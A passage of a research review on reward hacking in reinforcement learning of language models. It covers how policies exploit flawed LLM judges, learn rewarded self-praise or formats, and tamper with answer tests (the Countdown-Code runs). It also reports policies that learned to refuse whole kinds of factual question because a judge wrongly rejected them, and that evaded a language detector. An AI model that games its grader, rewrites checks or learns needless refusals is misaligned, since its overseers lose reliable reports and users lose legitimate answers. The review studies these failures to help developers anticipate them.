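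The researchers deliberately chose clear cases. They trained a policy only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest, and they dropped one planned pair because exposure and propensity did not disagree reliably enough. The perfect score therefore shows that exposure works when one pattern's exposure is clearly the highest, but not how often it would predict correctly when two patterns are nearly level.

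The other four runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern masked, so that a rule rejected it whatever the judge decided. This imitates a developer patching a known flaw. In two runs, the researchers masked the pattern with the highest FPR, which had not been the first exploited, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they masked the pattern that the policy had exploited first. One of these policies switched to the pattern with the next highest exposure, as predicted, and the other switched to the pattern ranked third. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs and FPR alone in none, but the researchers had chosen runs in which the two predictors disagreed.

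In the two runs where the researchers masked the first flaw, the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Under GRPO, the value of a reward depends on how many other responses to the same prompt also earn one. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, giving 1 for each accepted response and 0 for each rejected one. The mean reward is $q$, and the sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}$. An accepted response therefore gets the advantage

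$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one response in eight, that response gets an advantage of 2.5. If it accepts five, each gets 0.7.

Early in training, the judges vulnerable to the patterns accepted 19–23% of responses on hard prompts and 61–67% on easy ones. By the formula, an accepted response was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard prompts as on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of responses with the patterns on both sets of prompts, so they were no easier to fool on the hard ones.

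Dividing by the standard deviation explains only a small part of this difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to both very easy and very hard prompts. The standard deviations at acceptance rates of 21% and 64% are similar, so the division contributes a factor of only about 1.2. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes from subtracting the group's mean. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would therefore keep most of the gap but make each update smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division cuts the advantage by nearly a factor of three in groups of eight.

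A smaller advantage might only delay exploitation. On easy prompts, though, many patterns have a negative advantage on average, because the judge rejects them more often than it rejects the policy's ordinary answers. Apart from a constant, a pattern's expected advantage is

$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A pattern that fools the judge half the time has an expected advantage of about +0.7 on the hard prompts, where $q$ is 21%, and −0.3 on the easy ones, where $q$ is 64%. GRPO would therefore make the pattern more common on the hard prompts and less common on the easy ones.

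Multiplying this expression by the pattern's propensity gives the covariance between the pattern and the reward, divided by the reward's standard deviation, which is a version of the covariance condition for binary rewards. Lyu and colleagues tested this score in a secondary analysis, taking $q$ from the starting policy. It predicted the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs, as exposure did, and raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993. Most of the improvement came from easy prompts, where some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4 but were never exploited.

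The correction can change which pattern we expect to spread faster. In the earlier example, the more common pattern had the higher exposure, 3.1 against 2.8. But if the judge accepts 21% of all responses, the common pattern's FPR of 30% is only nine points above average, while the rarer pattern's FPR of 90% is 69 points above. Multiplying these differences by propensity gives 0.0036 for the common pattern and 0.0083 for the rarer one, so the rarer one should spread faster.

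This also helps explain the failed prediction among the masked runs. A fake system message ranked highest by exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the starting policy's responses overall, so it had almost no advantage, and it never spread. The corrected score did not put the right pattern first either, but it ranked that pattern second rather than third.

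In seven of the 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a flaw only on the hard prompts, and it never exploited one only on the easy prompts. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031 after correction for multiple tests), but it may not be due to difficulty alone, because the two sets of prompts also drew on different sources of problems. The difference in advantages remained when the researchers looked at one source alone, but they did not train policies on prompts from a single source.

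Difficulty can also increase a policy's propensity to exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, without training them on the games. In most cases, the models cheated more often as the games got harder. A natural policy might therefore produce more exploits on hard prompts and gain more from each one.

### When a second flaw takes over

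A policy can start by exploiting one flaw and end up exploiting another. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern took off 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of training. The later pattern's initial exposure was between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than that of any pattern that took off in the main runs.

The average acceptance rate explains how this can happen. In one of these runs, the policy first exploited a claim of authority that fooled the judge 61% of the time, much better than the starting average of about a fifth. As this pattern spread, the average rose towards 61% and the pattern's advantage shrank towards zero. An unsupported explanation, which fooled the judge 90% of the time, was then about 29 points above average and began to replace the claim of authority.

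In all six runs in the study where a second pattern spread, the judge accepted that pattern more often than the first. But a high FPR did not guarantee that a pattern would spread. In another run with the same two patterns, the explanation had disappeared from the policy's responses by the time it could have spread, and the claim of authority stayed dominant.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) derives a similar threshold for a policy that gives the same wrong answer to many prompts. Under simplifying assumptions, this answer gains on the correct ones if the share of prompts on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. The threshold rises with the pass rate, so training can first amplify a wrong answer and later suppress it. This suggests that a policy may not end up exploiting a flaw if it learns to solve its problems quickly enough.

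An audit of the starting policy therefore predicts the first exploit better than it predicts the last one. To anticipate a later exploit replacing the first, developers would need to keep measuring which patterns the policy still produces and how often the judge accepts them.

### Propensity without seeding

The case for exposure depends on propensity having a causal effect, and the seeding experiment gives only moderate evidence of that. The core runs had 112 pairs of run and pattern at each dose. The policy exploited the pattern in none of these pairs at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest. Exploitation rose with dose, as expected, but the test for a trend gave p = 0.056. All nine cases involved just four patterns, so the design had little power, and even the strongest possible trend would have given p = 0.017.

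*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) provides clearer evidence from a task in which the policy solves arithmetic puzzles but can also tamper with the test of its answer. Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models cheated in 80–90% of their responses at the peak, but Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

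To isolate the effect of the share of cheating examples, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and set that share to 5%, 10% or 20%. In all three small models tested, cheating took off latest with the 5% share. In one of them, it levelled off at about 19% of responses with that share and at 45–52% with the higher shares.

Fine-tuning may also influence which exploit a policy learns. A model fine-tuned on examples of cheating rewrote the test so that it always passed, while a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number. The two models also differed in size, so this comparison is only suggestive.

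Seeding also gives the policy a ready-made exploit, which it would otherwise have to produce by itself. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, none of the three control runs without seeding led to exploitation. In a further check with an unseeded policy and the fine-tuned judge from the earlier study, only five of 76,800 training responses contained any of the patterns. These results agree with the theory, since exposure was close to zero, but they do not test how well the theory ranks natural flaws.

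Policies sometimes find such flaws without seeding. Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy did, and Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten runs against an LLM judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. To test exposure on natural flaws, researchers would need to measure propensity before runs like these and check whether it predicts the outcome.

Such measurements would be difficult. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples could still have an exposure as high as 0.19 rewards per step. In a 300-step run, that would be fewer than 60 rewards, well below the 234 that preceded the onset of exploitation in even the quickest cases. But if the timing formula held at such low exposures, which nobody has tested, onset would come at around step 1,560. A policy trained for longer could therefore exploit a flaw the audit missed.

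EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* estimates how often a model produces rare exploits. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, this method gave a rate of three in a billion when the true rate was about three in ten thousand. The trend in the estimates still predicted perfectly which types of exploit would become common. However, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and EleutherAI considers the prediction task too easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that were not.

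Exposure also applies only to a pattern that the policy can repeat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the errors of a set of programming tests already in use, without adding any flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests accepted 15.3% of the starting model's programs that a stricter set rejected, although only about half of those programs were actually wrong. The rewarded errors did not become more common over 800 training steps. Together, they would have had high exposure, but they seem to have shared no feature that the policy could learn to produce.

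For the same reason, an audit can rank only the patterns on its list. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 known patterns on one small policy that answered math problems whose solutions were whole numbers. A larger policy might find a flaw that nobody thought to measure.

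## How a feature's link to quality affects when it is exploited

The patterns that Lyu and colleagues seeded replaced the answer. Many other features that judges favour appear within ordinary answers, good and bad. A polite closing line does not make a good answer worse, but a policy may write a paragraph of self-praise mostly when it has failed at the task. The reward for such a feature therefore depends partly on the quality of the answers that contain it, as well as on how often the policy produces it and how reliably the judge favours it.

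Wang and colleagues designed their test bed, CHERRL, to study how a feature's link to quality affects when a policy exploits it. They injected the same bonus into a judge in eight training runs and asked why the policy exploited it early in some runs, late in others and never in two.

### A judge with a known bias

The policy's reward is the sum of two judges' outputs:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

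$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the clean score, between 0 and 1, from an LLM judge that grades the answer against a rubric. A second judge looks only for the chosen feature and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs, so an answer with a clean score of 0.6 and the feature scores 1.1, while a perfect answer without the feature scores 1.0.

Because the two parts are recorded separately, the researchers could see whether a rising reward came from better answers or from the bonus. The clean score comes from an LLM judge (Qwen3.5-27B, which also served as the second judge), so it may have biases too. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand with the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This difference is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, but the check could not reveal faults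 in the rubrics.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on two datasets. VerInstruct, which comes from *VerIF* (2025), contains English instructions paired with ways to verify that an answer follows them. HealthBench contains medical conversations. Each run rewarded one of four features:

- particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and the closing phrase "feel free" on HealthBench
- a warm tone, meaning a blessing or a reassuring closing line
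- self-praise, usually a postscript claiming that the answer meets the request
- a rigid format with three labelled parts

### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues used two measures to date the start of exploitation. The first is the reward gap, the average difference between the biased and clean scores, which equals 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature according to a fixed text-matching rule. The researchers smoothed both measures over five steps. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, they then found the first step at which both measures passed their thresholds. The thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.12 for the reward gap (16% to 24% of answers earning the bonus) and from 15% to 30% for the feature share. The onset is the step that came up most often, and the interval runs from the earliest step to the latest.

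The intervals are narrow in most runs, so the exact thresholds make little difference. The exception is format on VerInstruct, where the interval runs from step 301 to step 443. An AI agent that read the training logs without seeing the separate scores placed the onsets at similar steps. Its best version was within 16 steps of the onset in five runs and 82 steps late for format, which was still inside the interval. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

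### The odds ratio

To explain the differences in onset, Wang and colleagues measured how each feature went with success in the first 60 steps, before any run had reached its onset. An answer counted as a success, $T$, if its clean score was above 0.5. With $B$ for an answer that contains the feature, the odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid T)\big)}{P(B\mid \neg T)\,/\,\big(1-P(B\mid \neg T)\big)}$$

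Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers succeed and 40 of those contain self-praise, so the odds of self-praise among successes are 40 to 360, or 0.11. Of the 600 failures, 90 contain it, so the odds are 90 to 510, or 0.18. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 0.63. A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and a ratio below 1 means self-praise is associated with failure. If self-praise were ten times rarer in both groups, the ratio would be 0.66, so we can infer very little from it about how common self-praise is.

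| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Onset step (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct, tone | not reported | none |
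| HealthBench, format | not reported | none |

Features with higher ratios were generally exploited sooner, and within each dataset this held without exception. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself makes a feature more common if it correlates with success, as can happen even with an unbiased reward, and that this gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. A feature that correlates with failure doesn't spread this way and may be suppressed.

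The ratios also seem to correlate with the damage. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training on VerInstruct without a bonus raised the policy's score from 31.7 to 33.3. The run that rewarded words and the run that rewarded format both ended at 27.3, and the self-praise run ended at 23.7. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The words and tone runs reached 44.4 and 43.2. They lost much of the gain but still ended above the starting point, so they count as reward hacking only in the loose sense. The self-praise run fell to 36.1. Self-praise did the most harm on both datasets, although the policy began to exploit it last.

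### How far the odds ratio explains the onsets

The rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83 across only six runs, and six unrelated pairs would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The runs are also not fully independent. Self-praise had a late onset on both datasets, so another trait specific to self-praise could explain those two onsets equally well. On HealthBench, the rewarded words and the rewarded tone were also similar, since both were friendly ways to end an answer.

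The largest ratios are also close to 1. At most, the results show that features associated with failure were exploited late. They provide almost no evidence about features with a strong positive link to success, because none of the six features had one.

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with a smaller and a larger bonus and concluded that the relationship held each time, but their figures for these runs suggest the opposite.

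| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: ratio over 60 steps, over 30 steps | Onset | Words on HealthBench: ratio over 60 steps, over 30 steps | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88, 0.93 | 316 | 0.79, 0.77 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86, 1.01 | 301 | 0.91, 0.78 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, 1.07 | 262 | 0.87, 0.81 | 70 |

The policy always exploited the words much earlier than the format. The odds ratio does not seem to explain this, since a higher ratio should mean earlier exploitation and the words have the lower ratio in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the ratio used in the main results, measured at 60 steps with a bonus of 0.5. The ratio for the same feature also varies by about 0.1 between runs, roughly the size of the differences among the four fastest features.

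Measuring over the first 60 steps of training creates another problem, because the feature and the success rate may both rise in that time. Suppose that 5% of answers have the feature and 30% succeed in the first 30 steps, and that 15% have it and 50% succeed in the next 30. Even if the feature is unrelated to success within each period, the combined answers give an odds ratio of about 1.26. A feature that is already spreading by step 60 can therefore have a high ratio because it spreads early, which reverses the proposed explanation. As this would predict, the ratio for words on HealthBench rises from 0.78 over 30 steps to 0.91 over 60 at the main bonus, but it hardly changes at a bonus of 0.3.

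Pooling data from different prompts can mislead in the same way. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't reinforce a closing phrase just because the phrase is common on easy prompts, which have a higher success rate.

The effect of a feature's link to quality also seems too small to explain the difference in timing. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a noise-free reward as selection in a population, where a behaviour grows in proportion to its current share and to how far its reward exceeds the average. The log-odds of a feature then rise at a rate set by its lead in reward over answers without it. Suppose half of all answers succeed, successes have a clean score of 1 and failures 0, and a rare feature adds 0.5 to the reward. With an odds ratio of 0.53, about 35% of answers with the feature succeed, which is 15 points below the rest, so its lead is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.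 With a ratio of 1.09, the lead is 0.52. The feature with the higher ratio should therefore spread about 1.5 times as fast, but on VerInstruct the policy began to exploit the words about four times as early as self-praise.

Differences in starting frequency could explain the rest of the spread in onsets. Under the same assumptions, a feature that starts at 0.1% takes about 3.5 times as long to reach 20% as one that starts at 5%. This rough model suggests that the association with success explains only part of the spread, even if its effect is real.

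### Growth after onset

Wang and colleagues separate how soon a policy discovers a bias (the onset) from how quickly it exploits the bias afterwards. In most runs, the feature spread quickly after onset. On HealthBench, the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, but the format on VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

Their explanation is that the format is hard to produce. They asked the untrained policy directly for each feature 300 times. It succeeded 100% of the time for words, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format.

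That difficulty seems too small to explain the whole delay. If two in three attempts at the format succeed, the average bonus per attempt is 0.33 instead of 0.5. When the bonus for words on HealthBench was cut to 0.3, the climb from 20% to 60% still took only 29 steps, up from 18. However, the format may have been harder to learn in training than to produce on request, because the policy had no instructions to use it and near misses got no bonus.

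More puzzlingly, the format grew at the same pace whatever the bonus. It reached 30% of high-scoring answers at step 311 with a bonus of 0.3, step 311 with 0.5 and step 312 with 1.0. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty, not reward, limits the growth. But if the bonus were driving the growth, more than tripling it should have had some effect, as it did for words. Perhaps structured answers earned higher clean scores, and the format would have spread without a bonus. The researchers could test this by counting how often the format appears in answers from the policy they trained on VerInstruct without a bonus, but they report only that policy's benchmark scores.

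This definition of onset also makes it hard to separate discovery from growth. Onset requires the policy to earn the bonus on at least 16% of its answers, so a feature that is found early but spreads slowly gets a late onset. With the main bonus, the format had reached 20% of high-scoring answers by step 171, 130 steps before its onset.

### The two runs without exploitation

In the two null runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the biased and clean scores stayed close together throughout. The gap between them is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so few answers can have earned it. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because both features are rare, since instruction-following answers seldom end with a blessing and medical answers seldom follow a rigid layout.

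Difficulty can't plausibly explain the difference for tone, because the policy could produce a warm closing almost every time on request, and on HealthBench it exploited this feature before any other. Something about the dataset must have caused the difference, but not necessarily the feature's frequency. For example, a blessing might break an explicit constraint in a VerInstruct prompt and so be associated with failure. For format, difficulty remains a possible cause too.

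The paper and its appendices don't give starting frequencies for any of the eight runs. The appendices contain only hints, such as a remark that the rewarded words already appeared in some VerInstruct answers before the onset. But it must be possible to calculate the frequencies from the training logs, because the reward gap at the first step divided by 0.5 is the share of answers that earned the bonus. Those shares could be used to check whether starting frequency alone predicts the order of the onsets.

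How often a policy samples a feature should affect when the feature is exploited, because the policy learns from a bonus only when it samples the feature. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that under GRPO, a correct answer's expected contribution to the update is proportional to how often the policy samples it.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested frequency more directly. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B to write a story about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for one word that changed from run to run.

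| Rewarded word | Share of stories with it before training | Steps until half of stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

The rarest word took more than nine times as long as "forgotten", so frequency can produce differences as large as those in CHERRL. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still rising when training stopped, which fits the suspicion that the two null runs were only slow. Prime Intellect concludes that no feature is too rare to be exploited, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from six words. The three lowest percentages correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the true rates are very uncertain, and the experiment included no word that was absent from the sample.

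The words also differed in how well they suited the story. "Copper" fitted in easily, as in a copper key, but the policy had to write a different kind of story to include "Tuesday". As a result, the company found that the share of stories containing each of nine other tracked words shifted by more than five percentage points. So even this experiment varied more than frequency. In coding tasks, Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate did not always bring an earlier onset.

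### Separating association from frequency

Two experiments changed a feature's association with success, or something close to it, without changing the feature itself. In another part of Prime Intellect's work, the policy wrote short texts under explicit constraints and got a hidden reward for the word "silver". The company then added a constraint that no word could contain the letter "v". Using "silver" now lowered the score on the visible task, yet the policy exploited the word more readily, the opposite of what we would expect if a negative link with success delays exploitation. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of association, because the constraint also made the whole task harder, which left less reward to gain by doing it properly. In related runs, "silver" reached half of all answers after 38 steps when the task was nearly impossible and after 58 to 77 steps when the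 policy could gradually improve at it.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with GRPO on factual questions, which usually need a web search, and mathematics problems, which do not. Some prompts contained an irrelevant instruction about how to mark the final answer, and the researchers varied the share of these prompts that were factual questions. When the share was 100%, adding the instruction to a new mathematics problem raised the agent's rate of searching by 21.7 percentage points. The increase was about 12 points when the share was 80% or 90%, and no more than 2.1 points when it was 70% or below.

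A moderate association may therefore have no effect while a strong one has a large effect, though Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once. They measured whether the policy learned to respond to a cue in the prompt, which it could not produce more of. A feature of the answer that earns a bonus might behave differently.

A direct test would vary a feature's frequency and its association with quality separately, while keeping its bonus the same. Before reinforcement learning, researchers could fine-tune the policy on 2,000 answers, half of them good and half poor, and add a warm closing line to either 12 or 120 of them. For each count, two thirds of the lines would go into good answers in one version (an odds ratio of about 2) and into poor answers in another (about 0.5). The answers would otherwise be identical across versions. The researchers would then need to sample several answers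 to each prompt to check that the policy had learned both the frequency and the association.

Under the simple growth model, if half of the policy's answers succeed, the tenfold difference in frequency should change the time to reach 20% by a factor of about 2.7, and the difference in association should change it by a factor of 2. Effects of that size should be detectable with enough repeated runs, which are essential because onset can vary widely between runs of the same recipe. CHERRL has only one run per setting. The design could also rotate frequencies across several features, as Lyu and colleagues did with their doses, so that a result does not depend on one feature. Runs with the bonus set to zero would measure how much of a feature's growth comes from the clean score alone.

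## Which judge errors spread to new prompts

If a judge accepts "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a policy can learn to give that answer, but the answer is useless for any other question. However, a judge that accepts any answer written in a certain form, such as a full sentence, rewards something the policy can do on every prompt. A judge can also be wrong about a kind of question, for example by rejecting correct answers about countries that no longer exist, and the policy may then learn to avoid such questions.

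In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi similarly separate errors that a policy can learn to trigger from errors tied to particular inputs, and conclude that the latter act much like noise. That seems right for errors on single answers, but is less clear for errors on whole kinds of question, because a policy can recognise its prompts even though it cannot choose them.

### Single answers

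In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared these errors in 814 GRPO runs. Two policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to answer short factual questions from memory or to say "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions, which the policy saw about five times each, and about 750 new questions for testing. The graders included an answer key, five LLM judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders with errors placed by hand.

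The policies kept many of the wrong answers that their judges accepted. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the gap was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function so that they shared no pattern. After the policy was trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions and 35–36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

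The policy had to see a question repeatedly to memorise these answers. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose by 12 percentage points when the policy saw a question for the second time, and by 24–28 points by the fifth. Training for 100 extra steps without more repetition added at most 3 points. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the policy saw each problem only once, so it could learn only from errors that followed a more general pattern.

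In a parallel case from programming, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared policies trained on the same 250 tasks with either the original tests or a much larger set. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but pass rates on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. The largest group of wrong programs that the original tests accepted contained 55 programs, all different, which left the policy little to reuse.

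### Forms and kinds

Yue and Vance put the different errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of the questions of every type | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
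| Accepts wrong answers, including those that other judges also accept | 26% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers on eight types of question | 77–87% |

The 9% figure leaves out errors that the judges share. Including them raises it to 26%, and the form of the answer and the kind of question explain half to two thirds of the shared part. The 9% figure can therefore understate how far a judge's acceptance of wrong answers spreads.

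The grader that favoured length accepted every right answer, and it accepted wrong answers of at least five words 80% of the time. Answers to new questions grew longer in all eight runs. This bias was artificial, unlike the length bias that reward models pick up from preference data, but both spread because a policy can lengthen its answer to any question.

A form of answer can also improve accuracy. When Llama trained against the OLMo judge, its answers to one set of questions roughly doubled in length, and it correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. With the answer key as grader, the figure was 12%. Yue and Vance read 14 of the corrected answers. Most gave a corrected year or place in a full sentence, but their audit had marked a few generously.

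### Twelve verdicts

The clearest case of a lost kind of question was the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire. At their default threshold, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that most policies rarely learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter, in one condition until they accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. This made the Qwen judge reject answers that it rated as very probably correct. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 0.96, below the threshold of about 0.98.

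The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12. The researchers then asked the trained policies for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Llama refused to answer 98% of the 187 former-state questions it had answered correctly before training, but only 1% of the present-day ones.

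Part of this loss comes from strictness alone. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until policies refused equally often overall, Llama lost 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen lost 19%. The researchers then built a grader to isolate the judge's verdicts on this kind of question. It copied the Mistral judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on the 12 correct answers.

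| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | Unseen former-state capitals Llama refused | Unseen former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The effect was even larger with a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the unseen questions about the capitals of former states when this grader accepted all 12 training answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Each figure is the average of three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% in the first case and from 79% to 100% in the second. Since nothing else about the grader changed, this is strong evidence that the 12 verdicts caused the increase in refusals.

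Results from a second category suggest that the problem extends beyond former states. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama policies trained against the strict judges refused 83% of the questions that the untrained policy had answered correctly and almost without variation. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. For Qwen, the three figures were 52%, 27% and 4%.

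Policies also picked up the judge's errors about a kind of case without seeing any question more than once. Policies that saw 3,840 questions once learned about as much of the judge's pattern of rejections as policies that saw 750 questions five times.

False acceptances can also spread this way. On one dataset, policies answered new questions more often when only their own judge would have accepted the wrong answer. A direct test showed no clear difference in how far false rejections and false acceptances spread, so whether the errors follow a visible pattern seems to matter more than whether they are rejections or acceptances.

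### From a tendency to a rule

The policy can treat two kinds of question more differently than the judge does. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The policy trained against it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

The reward itself helps explain why. Suppose a policy can recognise a kind of question but cannot tell which of its answers the judge will accept. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of them and the policy refuses a share $h$ of the questions, its average reward is

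$$a(1-h) + 0.5\,h = a + (0.5 - a)\,h$$

This is linear in $h$, so the best policy refuses every question of that kind when $a$ is below one half and refuses none when $a$ is above it. At an acceptance rate of 54%, the best policy answers all of them, and at 16% it answers none.

The same arithmetic may explain why rejecting four correct answers affected Llama so much. If the grader accepts all 12 correct answers to the 17 training questions and rejects the five wrong ones, it accepts 71%. Rejecting four of the correct answers lowers this to 47%, just below the level at which refusing and answering earn equal reward. But Qwen's refusals rose more gradually, and Yue and Vance found that a rule based on expected reward did not explain the differences between judges. The KL penalty and the short training may keep a policy from always refusing or never refusing.

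In seven of eight comparisons, Qwen refused a smaller share of former-state capitals than its judge rejected. It still applied the judge's tendency too broadly. At the strictest setting, it refused 31–58% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, compared with 62–95% for Llama.

Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, the policy gets no useful signal there and cannot improve. But when "I don't know" earns 0.5, rejected answers score below refusals, so the policy learns to refuse. It may also find another way to avoid rejection. In an experiment where the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese, and another added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify the text.

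### Why overall scores miss the loss

A strict judge mostly changed which questions the policy refused, not how many. Per 100 new questions, policies trained against the judges refused 25.5 that they had previously answered correctly. Policies that were trained with random rejections and refused equally often refused 26.6 such questions.

The lost category was also small, with only 11 former-state capitals that Llama had answered correctly before training among the 750 questions in the ordinary test set. A refusal gets half the credit of a right answer, so refusing all 11 would lower the score by only about 0.7 points out of 100, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences between runs.

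Unless developers break down refusals by kind of question, they could choose a threshold that looks good and miss that the model refuses many questions of one kind. When the Qwen and Mistral judges accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama scored 81–82 on new questions, almost the same as at the default threshold, and gave about a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused an average of 42% of the questions about former-state capitals with the Qwen judge and 38% with the Mistral judge, although single runs ranged from 10% to 68%.

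Averages can hide losses in other kinds of training as well. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy stayed level or rose.

### Shared errors in a jury

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When one of Yue and Vance's strict judges rejected a correct answer on this dataset, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges at the same strictness rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states. Policies trained on its verdicts refused 95% (Llama) and 85% (Qwen) of questions about the capitals of former states not seen in training.

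The jury still separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately than a single judge did, and at a looser threshold it would have rejected only two to four of the 12. That looser jury might have caused a smaller loss, but Yue and Vance did not train a policy with it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a jury contains. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The effective number of votes is

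$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. For simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority vote was about 94% accurate, and better ways of combining the real judges' votes closed at most 11% of that gap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that, in rubric grading, the judges' median score did not clearly beat the best single judge on any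 of seven panels.

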